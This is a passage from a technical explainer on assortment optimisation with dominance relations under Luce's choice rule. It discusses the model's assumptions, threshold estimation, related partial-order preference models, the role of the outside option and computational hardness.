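All these results assume that the seller knows which products dominate which. In the phone plan example, the company infers dominance from the plans' features and uses past sales only to estimate utilities. It never offered a dominated plan alongside the plan that dominated it, so it cannot tell from its sales whether customers would have ignored the dominated plan. A seller who follows the algorithm will never collect this evidence either. The seller could test the assumption by offering a dominated product alongside the one that dominates it, and would lose no revenue if the model is right. If customers buy the dominated product, the assumed dominance is wrong.

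Estimating an arbitrary dominance relation is difficult because there are over six trillion possibilities for just ten products. With a threshold, only one number must be estimated in addition to the utilities. In *The Focal Multinomial Logit Model*, Guan, Nip and colleagues (2026) study a family of models that includes several kinds of threshold. They analyse when sales data identify the parameters and give a method for finding their maximum-likelihood values. They report that, in tests on real and synthetic data, these models can increase revenue.

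The closest work on more general dominance is *A Partial-Order-Based Model to Estimate Individual Preferences Using Panel Data*, by Jagabathula and Vulcano. They infer a partial order of each customer's preferences from her purchase history and records of which products were available or on promotion. On each visit, the customer draws a full ranking consistent with that order and buys the highest-ranked product she considers. Unlike in the two-stage Luce model, she can buy an inferior product when she overlooks a better one, so a single unexpected purchase does not refute the partial order. Flores and colleagues report that this approach predicted individual purchases better than the leading alternatives.

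Even if the seller knows the dominance relation, the results depend on the assumption that the outside option neither dominates any product nor is dominated by one. In the example with products A, B and C, the outside option has a utility of 55 and the highest product utility is 26. If the threshold of 1.6 applied to the outside option, the outside option would dominate all three products and nobody would buy anything. The algorithm does allow for customers who are more likely to leave when the shop doesn't stock a product, perhaps because they look for it elsewhere.

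The results also depend on Luce's rule, which counts near-duplicates as separate products. If customers treated the hundred weak products that together earned $76 as a single product, it would earn less than $5, and the seller would earn more by offering the $100 product alone.

Finally, the model assumes that all customers have the same utilities and dominance relation. With just two types of customer, the assortment problem is NP-hard even under Luce's rule without dominance.
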